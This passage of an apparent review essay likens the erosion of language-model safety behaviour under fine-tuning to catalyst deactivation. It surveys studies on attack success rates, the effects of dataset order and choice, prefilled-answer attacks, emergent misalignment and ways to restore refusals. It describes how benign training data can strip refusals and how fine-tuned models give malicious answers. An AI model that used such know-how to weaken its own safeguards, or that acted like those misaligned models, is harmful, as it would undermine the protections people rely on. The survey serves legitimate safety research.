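The reported fall in the composite score is also surprisingly large. The paper defines the score as the average of the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts, a truthfulness score, and 100 minus a bias score. Even a fall in refusals from 100 per cent to zero would lower this average by only 33.3 points, but it fell by 66.5. Truthfulness and freedom from bias would have had to lose almost 100 points between them, which would be an extraordinary result of training on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues use the same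 91.4 as the model's initial refusal rate, so the curve may show refusals alone. The decline is credible, since other researchers found it too, but the exact fractions deserve less trust.

### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used a simpler measure and varied the order. Their three tasks were completing computer code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They ran all six possible orders on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, again with LoRA and 5,000 examples per task, and after each task they sent the model 240 plainly worded harmful requests. A separate classifier model judged the answers. These are the attack success rates for Llama in the unprotected runs:

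| Order of tasks | Start | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, German, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| German, code, science | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, German | 5.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| German, science, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, German | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

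All six orders left the model less safe than it started. The average final rate of harmful answers was 33.5 per cent for Llama and 68.7 per cent for Mistral, which had started at 52.1. A smaller check on Google's Gemma-2-9B found an average rise from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. Llama's rate rose by more percentage points than Mistral's (27.7 against 16.6), but Mistral lost more on the catalyst's scale, which counts the prompts that draw no harmful answer. On that scale, Llama kept 0.71 of its "activity" and Mistral kept 0.65.

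The final rate varied widely around the average, depending on the order of the datasets. Llama ended anywhere between 19.6 and 52.1 per cent after training on the same 15,000 examples. The effect of a dataset also depended on which ones came before it. Science questions added 4.6 points when they came first and 21.7 when they followed German and code. Code added 24.6 points when it came first but lowered the rate by 14.2 points when it followed German and science. A developer could not have predicted the final rate by measuring each dataset separately and adding the results.

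Safety also declined unevenly. When code was the first task, that round raised the attack success rate by 24.6 points, out of a final rise of 37.5 or 27.9 points depending on the order of the other two tasks. Across both models, the rate fell in 8 of the 24 rounds that came second or third. Some of these falls are probably noise, since the sampling error on a rate from 240 prompts is about three points. Noise is a less likely explanation for the falls of 15.0, 14.2 and 8.7 points, which all happened when code was the final task. The model may have become more cautious again, or it may have become worse at writing harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues suggested about overfitting. Either change would lower the attack success rate, so the rate alone can't show which happened.

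Over-refusal also fell. Llama's refusal rate on a set of especially difficult harmless prompts dropped from 72.4 per cent to an average of 12.3 per cent after three tasks, and Mistral's dropped from 13.0 to 4.0 per cent. Fine-tuning seems to have made both models more willing to answer, which helps people asking harmless questions. A decaying catalyst may lose selectivity as well as activity. Here the models refused fewer harmful requests, which corresponds to lost activity, but selectivity partly improved because they also refused fewer harmless ones.

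Even the number of rounds is a poor measure of exposure. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three rounds, keeping the total at 936 weight updates, the same as in a single code round. The rate rose by 22.9 points on Llama, close to the 24.6 from the single round, but by 17.5 points on Mistral, more than twice the single-round rise of 7.1.

### The disagreement about order

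Guo and colleagues also tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and found that order hardly mattered. Their unprotected scores ended between 40.5 and 44.9, a range of 4.4 points, compared with 32.5 on Llama in the other study.

The training method is unlikely to be the reason. Both teams used LoRA adapters of the same size on the same parts of the network, with the same peak learning rate, three epochs and 5,000 examples per task. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order on Llama with three seeds, the final rate had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

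The difference in measures could explain part of the gap. If refusal is a third of the composite score and the other two parts do not depend on order, a 32.5-point range in refusals would become a 10.8-point range in the composite, still more than twice what Guo and colleagues found. The models also differ, although both papers include Mistral-7B, whose final rate in the six-order study ranged from 57.9 to 76.2 per cent.

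The tasks are the most plausible explanation. Code completion, German summaries and science questions differ in language and answer format, while medicine and law are both in English and require specialist reasoning. Two similar datasets may push the weights in similar directions, which would make their order matter less. Neither team ran the other's tasks, so this remains a guess. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model on very different datasets should still expect order to matter, since it did for both models that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested in full.

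### Which examples do the damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Without protection, the attack success rate averaged over the four stages was 44.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 36.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.6 for Qwen3-4B. The standard deviations were large, at 22.5, 13.6 and 7.7 points, and the researchers attribute large variations of this kind to differences between the stages. Here too, a developer can learn little from the average about the model's state after a particular round.

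In their more informative experiment, Bach and colleagues varied which 3,000 of Dolly's about 15,000 examples they used for fine-tuning. They calculated each example's gradient (the slope of the error), whose size shows how strongly the example affects the model's training. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the examples with the largest gradients, on those with middling gradients and on a random selection.

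| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Fine-tuning on the same number of harmless examples from one dataset raised the success rate of attacks on Llama by either 1.7 or 11.9 points, depending on which examples the researchers picked. The more damaging examples were mostly tasks, such as classification, whose expected answers are much shorter than the model's usual replies.

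The direction in which training moves the weights matters as well as the distance, so the effect of examples with large gradients is not simply that they move the weights further. When Bach and colleagues limited the size of each step in their four-task sequence, Qwen2.5's average rate fell only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests this more directly. After a benign fine-tune of a multilingual model, the rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as marked by a classifier, rose by 14.1 points. The researchers then made two random changes to the original weights, each as large as the fine-tune's own change in every part of the network. The rate moved by +0.3 and −0.3 points, with no detectable rise in either case. They describe this test as exploratory, and it covers only one fine-tune.

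The same paper offers some evidence that the loss can be gradual within a single round. With only a quarter of the weight change applied, the Korean rate rose by an average of 4.0 points over three training runs, roughly in proportion to the 14.1-point rise from the full change in one of those runs. Bach and colleagues, however, build on earlier work that describes a "safety basin", a region of weight settings in which a model stays safe. The weights can move inside the basin with little effect, but safety collapses abruptly at the edge. There would be little warning of this collapse in a model near the edge, much as a packed bed can deliver normal product until the poison front nears the outlet. The two findings are compatible if some fine-tunes stay well inside the basin and others cross its edge.

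### Medical models that became safer or less safe

Comparisons of released medical models with general models show that the results of real fine-tuning vary widely. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, paired 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated patient room and received 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model counted a violation whenever the response broke at least one principle of the American Medical Association's code of ethics.

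The medical model had the lower violation rate in 7 of the 14 pairs. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. Google's MedGemma did worse with 4 billion parameters and better with 27 billion.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They asked a range of models 1,100 dangerous medical questions and had another model judge the written answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 61.2 per cent for the UltraMedical version of Llama-3.1-8B and only 4.8 per cent for another medical fine-tune of the same model.

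The starting levels help to explain the conflict. Every Llama model had a violation rate above 60 per cent in the robot test, which left much more room for improvement than the 1.6 per cent at which Llama began in the written test. The form of the answer may also matter, because a robot controller has to issue structured commands, and Nakao and Takemoto point to evidence that refusals carry over poorly to such formats. A lower violation rate after fine-tuning in one of these settings therefore does not show that the model became safer in the other.

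Both teams compared finished products from different developers, so they cannot show which part of the training caused a difference. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version that differs only in its medical fine-tuning. The medical version did worse on every safety-related measure. But these measures concern clinical judgment more than refusal. One counts how often a patient's demographic details biased the model's decision (13 of 40 cases after fine-tuning, 6 of 40 before).

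The gap between 61.2 and 4.8 per cent is the hardest of these results to fit into the catalyst comparison. Li and colleagues infer from it that the damage depends on how developers train a model as well as on whether they use medical data. One round of medical fine-tuning therefore has no standard effect, and an average over many medical models would be a poor guide to the next one.

The evidence on repeated fine-tuning is also narrow. The three studies of successive rounds used LoRA on open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, for three to five rounds. Qi and colleagues changed all the weights of Llama-2 and included a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both models date from 2023 and they tested only single rounds. How fast a much larger current model loses safety behaviour over ten or twenty rounds is an open question. Guo and colleagues cite work suggesting that larger models revert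 more strongly when fine-tuned, but did not test this.

### Updates and calendar time

Time on stream is a useful measure of catalyst deactivation because conditions in the reactor are fairly steady, but fine-tuning has no comparable unit. Five updates on harmful examples took Llama-2 from 0.3 to 50.0 per cent on one test, while 936 updates on science questions took Llama-3-8B from 5.8 to only 10.4 per cent on another. The models and tests differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. To estimate the loss, a developer has to know how many updates there were, what they taught the model, in what order, and with what settings.

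A model's safety behaviour does not wear off with time or use, because answering questions does not change the model's weights. If someone sends it the same prompts under the same conditions a year later, the attack success rate will be the same apart from random variation in the answers. A catalyst cannot stay unchanged in use, because the feed it processes also fouls or poisons it.

A model with fixed weights can still become less safe to use, because attackers find new ways to phrase requests and companies use the model in settings that its safety training did not cover. The Llama figures above show how much the setting can matter, with unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of written medical questions and violations in more than 60 per cent of cases when Llama models controlled a robot. Part of that gap comes from different prompts and judges, but none of it requires a change in the weights.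 Regeneration has no counterpart here, because the model has lost nothing. Reloading the original checkpoint would not help, and the developer would have to do new safety training or restrict how people use the model.

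## Whether the loss is a deposit or a return to earlier behaviour

Premise 2 is that the loss comes from something removable that fine-tuning adds. A rising attack success rate does not test this premise, because at least three changes could produce it. Fine-tuning may add a habit of complying that covers intact safety behaviour, as coke covers active sites. It may overwrite the weights that produced the refusals. It may also make the model revert towards its state before safety training.

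| Account | Inside the fine-tuned model | What should bring refusals back | Data that should do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | The signals that led to refusals are still there | A small correction | Data that teach the model to comply |
| Overwriting | Those signals are weak or gone | About as much safety training as the first time | Data that change the same weights |
| Reversion | Activity resembles that of the earlier model | Depends on how much safety training survives | Almost any data |

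These accounts can overlap. Reversion describes the behaviour the model moves towards, while covering and overwriting describe what happens to its safety training during that change. A model could return to its earlier behaviour and still retain much of what it learned in safety training.

### Evidence that refusals survive

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a condition they called shallow alignment. If so, fine-tuning can do a lot of damage by changing only how answers begin. Ordinary instruction data may be enough, because its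 answers start helping immediately.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for surviving refusals inside the network. (A different Guo wrote *SafeAnchor*.) They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until its attack success rate was zero, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples in 25 updates. The attack success rate rose to 59.6 per cent in a model given about 10,000 extra safety examples, and to 85.7 per cent in one given 256.

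They then examined the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for a particular prompt. At every layer they converted the activations into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last, and calculated a margin:

m = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token

In the safety-trained model, the margin turned positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never turned positive. The researchers describe this as a routing failure, in which the model still detects that a request is harmful but no longer turns this into a refusal. This is good evidence for covering, though it is only correlational.

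The causal test copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9 per cent of the original margin, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the final conversion into token scores comes after that layer. Copying its output would restore most of the margin whatever fine-tuning had done to the rest of the network.

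In another test, Guo, Chen and colleagues made the fine-tuned models begin every answer with a short apology. The attack success rate fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model with more safety training and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with less. Both had the same fine-tuning, so the larger fall in the first suggests that some of its extra safety training had survived. The fall alone is weak evidence of this, since a model with no safety training might also continue an apology as a refusal. Refusals also come back after very little new safety training, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning has overwritten them.

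Heavier fine-tuning gives a different result. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 28.0 per cent, where guessing would score 25. This looks like large-scale overwriting. Even 100 examples lowered the score to 55.0 per cent. That removes almost a third of the margin over guessing, which is more than the "mild" loss the paper describes. LoRA training on 5,000 examples lowered the MMLU score by only 3.3 points but raised the attack success rate from 6.2 to 44.8 per cent. A model can therefore lose much of its safety behaviour while keeping most of its knowledge.

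Other researchers have also found that fine-tuning preserves much of the earlier model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that a model's error on harmful text responds to weight changes in much the same way before and after fine-tuning. The paper infers that safety behaviour moves to less influential regions of the weights rather than being erased. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that fine-tuning in general keeps a model's internal features but changes how the model uses them.

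*Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers fed an earlier model's activations into the middle layers of a fine-tuned version of it. The later fine-tuned layers then produced the earlier behaviour. Those layers could evidently still use the old activations, but the experiment does not show that the fine-tuned model could still produce them, because the earlier model supplied them. The result is also hard to reconcile with the routing account, because correct activations in the middle of the network would not repair the damage if it were always in the last layers. The location of the damage may depend on the behaviour and on the training method.

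### The pull of earlier training

Before safety training, a language model goes through pretraining, a much longer phase in which it learns to predict general text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property it calls elasticity. Elasticity consists of resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of more thoroughly aligned models to return to that behaviour faster when later training pushes them towards it.

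Their explanation depends on the volume of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The compression of a dataset therefore measures how well the model has learned it. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a tiny one D₃ (later fine-tuning). They prove that, as D₃ grows, compression gets worse on both of the others at rates related by

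rate for D₂ ≈ k × rate for D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 100,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiff spring (the large dataset) gives very little and the weak one gives a lot.

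In the experiments, performance fell quickly at first and much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

The proof is seriously limited as an account of repeated fine-tuning because it assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, and so ignores the order of training. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, fine-tuning Llama on three datasets left it much less safe in some orders than in others. The volume of data may explain why safety training is lost more easily, but it cannot explain those differences.

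Poppi and Lukas (2026) tested for reversion more directly in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. They used a model's training history to calculate a reversion direction, which points from the safety-trained model's activations back towards a reference for its earlier state. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and measured how closely the drift in its activations followed that direction. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after 20. A cosine of 1 would mean that all the drift was in the reversion direction, while a random direction in such a large space would give a value near 0. At 0.65, the reversion direction accounts for about 42 per cent of the squared length of the drift.

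Blocking movement along this direction lowered the model's harmfulness after 100 updates from 19.0 to 8.5 per cent, with little effect on its performance on the new task. This is the best causal evidence for reversion, because it shows that the movement contributes to the loss, but it may not be the only cause. The remaining 8.5 per cent may have been there before fine-tuning or may come from changes in other directions, and Poppi and Lukas do not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety. With the block in place, the cosine also ended at −0.21, which means the model moved slightly away from its earlier state. Part of the benefit may have come from this movement as well as from preventing a return.

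### How harmless updates can turn harmful

Reversion does not explain why training on maths problems, for example, should move the weights that control refusals at all. Only a few directions among a network's billions of weights seem to matter much for safety, so an update for an unrelated task should hardly touch them by chance. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can begin in this harmless way and then turn towards the sensitive directions.

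For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safety behaviour is approximately

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to a change in each direction. The argument needs three conditions:

1. F is large in only a few directions.
2. The first fine-tuning updates have almost no component in those directions.
3. As the weights move, the slope of the fine-tuning error changes in a way that bends later updates towards them.

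An example with two weights shows how this works. Suppose x matters for the new task and y matters for safety, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning error is E = −x − cxy. At the start, changing y has no effect on the error, so the first update moves only x. Once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the error, so training begins to move y as well. Early on, x ≈ t and y ≈ ct²/2, where t is training time. If the safety loss is ½λy², it comes to

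λc²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by 16. Someone testing the model would see the loss barely change at first and then rise steeply, although the weights moved smoothly throughout. Springer and colleagues prove a more general result, that the loss in early training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. A developer who extrapolated from the first part of the run would badly underestimate the later loss.

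The evidence for the conditions is uneven. Springer and colleagues confirmed that F is concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure the bending in condition 3, which is central to the argument, because the calculation requires too much computation for models of this size. Instead they measured how far the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. This overlap separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones under full fine-tuning, with one exception, but showed no clear relation to the damage under LoRA.

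Their results also contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 maths problems. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on the same maths problems. The theorem describes what happens when all three conditions hold, and nobody has shown how often they do.

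An experiment in *Lost in Refusal* raises another doubt. A quarter of a weight change should cause a sixteenth of the loss under the formula for Δu. In the paper's Korean test, that would have raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 0.9 points, but the rate rose by 4.0. The comparison is rough because the formula holds only for small changes and describes probabilities, not counts of unsafe answers. Still, the measured loss began earlier than the formula suggests.

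Better evidence supports the broader claim that avoiding conflict with safety at the start is not enough. Guo, Chen and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. Fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples still produced attack success rates of 53 to 55 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports a measurement on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on narrow data, returned it to pretraining data, and split the resulting rise in error on the narrow data into two parts:

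ΔE ≈ ∇E · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The first part is large when the new training directly opposes the old. The second part depends on the curvature, H, and can raise the error even when the two kinds of training do not conflict. The second part mattered more as the share of narrow data in the fine-tuning mix increased. This supports condition 1, that small movements can destroy a behaviour if it sits in a sharply curved valley. It does not test condition 3, because H is the curvature of the old behaviour's error, not the new task's.

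### The driving force and the rebound force

Narrow data also matter in Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives a safe answer, and split its change at each step of fine-tuning into two forces. The driving force D comes from the training data, while the rebound force R comes from the model's own current answers. In the simplest form of their equation, for a single token,

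ΔS ∝ q(1 − q)(D + R)

D = Σ p(i) [s(i) − u(i)]

R = (1 − q) Σ u(i)² − q Σ s(i)²

Here q is the model's chance of giving a safe answer, and p(i) is how often token i comes next in the training data. The model's probability of choosing token i is s(i) in answers that turn out safe and u(i) in answers that turn out unsafe. D is positive when the training data look more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones.

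R depends on how much the first token varies within each kind of answer. The sum of squares is 1 if an answer always starts with the same token and 0.1 if it is equally likely to start with any of ten. For example, suppose a model answers safely 90 per cent of the time and its unsafe answers are equally likely to start with any of ten tokens. If its refusals always start with the same token, R = 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89. If its refusals are also equally likely to start with any of ten tokens, R = −0.08. The pull away from safety is about eleven times as strong when refusals always start with the same token.

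R pulls a model towards a balance between safe and unsafe answers, so it makes a very safe model less safe and a very unsafe one safer. This differs from elasticity because R does not refer to pretraining, although both are described with the word "rebound".

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained the models to give safe answers using four datasets, which ranged from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca instructions. At equal levels of safety, the models that had learned from narrower data lost it faster with both kinds of fine-tuning. How fast a model loses safety behaviour therefore depends partly on how it acquired that behaviour.

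The experiment is less convincing as proof that unrelated data set off a rebound. Alpaca's answers comply with the user's requests, which may itself make the model less likely to refuse. The researchers had also trained every model on Alpaca before teaching it safety, so that it could follow instructions. The later Alpaca training therefore used familiar data, which models relearn faster, according to the same paper. These problems don't affect the comparison between narrow and varied safety data, since all the models had the same Alpaca training. Huang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the two forces, which are too complex to measure directly in a large model.

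### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. This differs from the failures described so far, in which models answer requests they should refuse. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. These models are more like a catalyst that makes the wrong product than one that works slowly. Nickel from heavy oil, for example, makes a cracking catalyst produce more unwanted hydrogen and coke.

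Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, interprets the effect as an erosion of earlier alignment. He identifies a shared dimension in the model's activations that governs aligned behaviour, and finds that both insecure code and misaligned answers in general activate it. Narrow training on code could then weaken safety everywhere by interfering with this mechanism. The rival explanation is that the model takes on a persona that would write insecure code and also behave badly elsewhere.

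In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. This is difficult to explain as erosion, because if learning to write such code simply wore down the safety training, the request should have made little difference. The request does, however, change what the code implies about the character of whoever wrote it.

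Experiments by Huang and colleagues support the same conclusion. The team chose to start with base models, most of which had no safety training to lose, and fine-tuning on misaligned answers still made them misaligned. A few steps of training on benign answers then removed most of the misbehaviour. These models had behaved better before the misaligned fine-tuning, so returning to their earlier behaviour was an improvement.

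Drake and Eberstadt (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026) found a persona direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B. When they added it to another model that shared only its pretraining with the first, 2.8 per cent of that model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. Removing the direction from a badly misaligned model cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. These results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on a character already available from pretraining.

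However, removing the persona does not work like removing a deposit. Removing the direction left about half of the misbehaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from this direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent, and in a smaller model from about 24 to 50 per cent. Steering away from random directions did not cause a rise. The model evidently has other ways to learn the same bad behaviour, and blocking one can make the result worse.

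On the same insecure code, LoRA also produced more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning, 3.4 per cent against 0.3 per cent. Guo, Chen and colleagues found the opposite order for the loss of refusals, with attack success rates of 2.4 per cent after LoRA and 75.4 per cent after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The models and data differ, but the contrast suggests that emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals have partly different causes. A repair that restores refusals may therefore leave emergent misalignment in place.

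### The catalyst mechanism that fits best

Fouling explains why refusal signals can survive and return quickly. It also has one literal counterpart: a LoRA correction, stored separately and added to the original weights, can be removed to restore the earlier model exactly. But unlike coke, which is only waste, the correction contains the skill the developer wanted. The experiments have not isolated a part of it whose only effect is the loss of safety.

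Catalyst poisoning is a good analogy for the concentration of safety behaviour in a few sensitive directions. It doesn't explain how quickly that behaviour recovers, because a poison such as sulphur is very hard to remove from a nickel catalyst.

Sintering resembles a return to earlier behaviour in that the metal moves towards a more stable state without any deposit, and the decline often levels off. But sintering is hard to undo in a plant, while a lightly fine-tuned model can regain its refusals from a handful of examples.

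A better match is a metal catalyst that turns back into its oxide. Plants often receive nickel catalysts as oxide and activate them with hydrogen, which converts the oxide into active metal. Exposure to air or too much steam can turn the metal back into oxide, and hydrogen can then activate the catalyst again. Safety training corresponds to the first activation, and the model's return to earlier behaviour corresponds to the return of the oxide. The analogy is imperfect because the catalyst gains oxygen as it reverts, whereas a model has no single ingredient to gain or lose.

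On this comparison, premise 2 is too specific, because a loss can be reversible without being a deposit. The developer can then repair it by repeating some of the original treatment. This applies best to light fine-tuning, after which much of the safety training seems to survive. The Llama model whose general knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing had lost far more than its refusals, and its developer would do better to reload the old checkpoint and fine-tune again with gentler settings.

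## How well safety behaviour can be restored, and what repair leaves behind

A developer whose model has lost safety behaviour can reload an old checkpoint, give the model more safety training, or edit its weights directly. Premise 3 requires the repair to restore the original state at tolerable cost, and to do so repeatedly. The share of the loss that a repair recovers is

R = (repaired − fine-tuned) / (original − fine-tuned)

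where each term is the model's score on one safety test at that stage. R is 0 if the repair had no effect and 1 if the score is back where it started. A value above 1 means that the model now does better on the test than it originally did, which is only an improvement if it doesn't also refuse more harmless requests.

### Going back to a stored checkpoint

Reloading the checkpoint from before fine-tuning returns every weight to its old value, so R is 1 on every test. A chemical plant has no equivalent, because it cannot copy its catalyst. A developer needs little storage to keep the checkpoint, since a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes.

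The main drawback of reloading a safe checkpoint is that the model loses the skills it has gained since. A refinery that discards a spent catalyst keeps the fuel it has already made, but a model's gains from fine-tuning are in the weights that reloading replaces. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medicine, then law, then code, and later finds that most of the damage to its safety training came from the medical data. The last safe checkpoint is the original model, so going back to it means redoing all three rounds.

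Repeating the fine-tuning may also bring back the loss of safety behaviour. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, a software library that weakens models with a fixed fine-tuning recipe so that researchers can compare repairs on the same damage. In one run, a single pass of LoRA training on harmless code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent. A developer who reloaded the original model and repeated this training would end up with a rate of about 13.6 per cent again.

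Going back therefore helps mainly if the developer changes the second training run, for instance by choosing other data, training more gently or mixing in safety examples. Switching models can also make a large difference. For example, training on code lowered Qwen3-4B's average refusal rate by only 0.3 points.

### Retraining on safety data

To keep the new skill, a developer can repeat some of the safety training on the fine-tuned model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate safe answers to harmful prompts. In preference training, each harmful prompt comes with both a safe and an unsafe answer, and the model learns to favour the safe one.

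A common form of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the error

E = −log σ(β [log (p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log (p(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe))])

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, p₀ is its probability when the repair began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The error falls as the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one, and the model does not have to reproduce the safe answer's exact wording. If the safe answer becomes twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39.

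Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on harmful answers to remove their safety behaviour, then compared DPO with five other training methods for restoring it. Their unsafety score is the share of 1,900 harmful questions to which a model gives an unsafe answer. Three judge models decide by majority vote whether each answer is unsafe.

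DPO generally restored the most safety to Llama, except when the damage was done with LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. DPO also reduced general ability the most, on tests of knowledge, maths, reading and common sense. The researchers suggest that models trained by imitation learn the surface wording of the safe answers, while models trained with DPO learn the preference behind them. A safety dataset of 950 examples covering 19 kinds of harm worked better than one of 500 examples covering ten.

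Other methods could also reduce a model's abilities. In one case, retraining with LoRA lowered Llama's average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer instruction-following, such as giving answers in the wrong format, so the model may have kept more of its knowledge than the score implies.

Most attempts to make Gemma unsafe failed. When the researchers gave these largely undamaged models more safety training, three of the six methods made them less safe. A refinery would not heat a clean catalyst to burn off coke, because the heat could only do harm, and routinely repairing models that may not need it seems to carry a similar risk.

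All the damage in these experiments was deliberate, so they may understate how well retraining works after benign fine-tuning. As the previous section described, refusals can return after very little new safety training if the fine-tuning was light.

### A correction that avoids the new skill

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a repair that aims to change the weights as little as possible where the new skill is sensitive. It uses two datasets. One contains harmful text, on which the model's error should rise. The other contains examples of the new task, on which the error should rise by no more than 0.1. The basic weight change is

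Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇E_harm

where ∇E_harm is the slope of the error on harmful text and H is the curvature of the task error, which says how sharply that error rises as the weights move in each direction. Suppose that two directions raise the error on harmful text equally fast, but the task error curves 100 times as sharply along one of them. The method then moves the weights only a hundredth as far in that direction. Exact curvature is too expensive to calculate for a large model, so the researchers approximate it and confine the correction to the LoRA weights.

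Three models were fine-tuned on general instructions and tested with 382 prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates.

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer already begun | 47.4% | 78.4% | 63.0% | 0.50 |

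The repair restored nearly all the safety behaviour measured by the ordinary test and removed little of the new skill. Fine-tuning had lowered Llama-3.1's error on the new task from 1.9 to 1.2, and the repair raised it only to 1.3.

The last row comes from a harder test, in which the researchers began each answer with four tokens that were not part of a refusal. A model passes only if it still goes on to refuse. The original Llama often failed, which fits the idea that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The repaired model failed even more often, and its R was 0.50, compared with 0.93 on the ordinary test. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have concluded that the model was almost fully restored.

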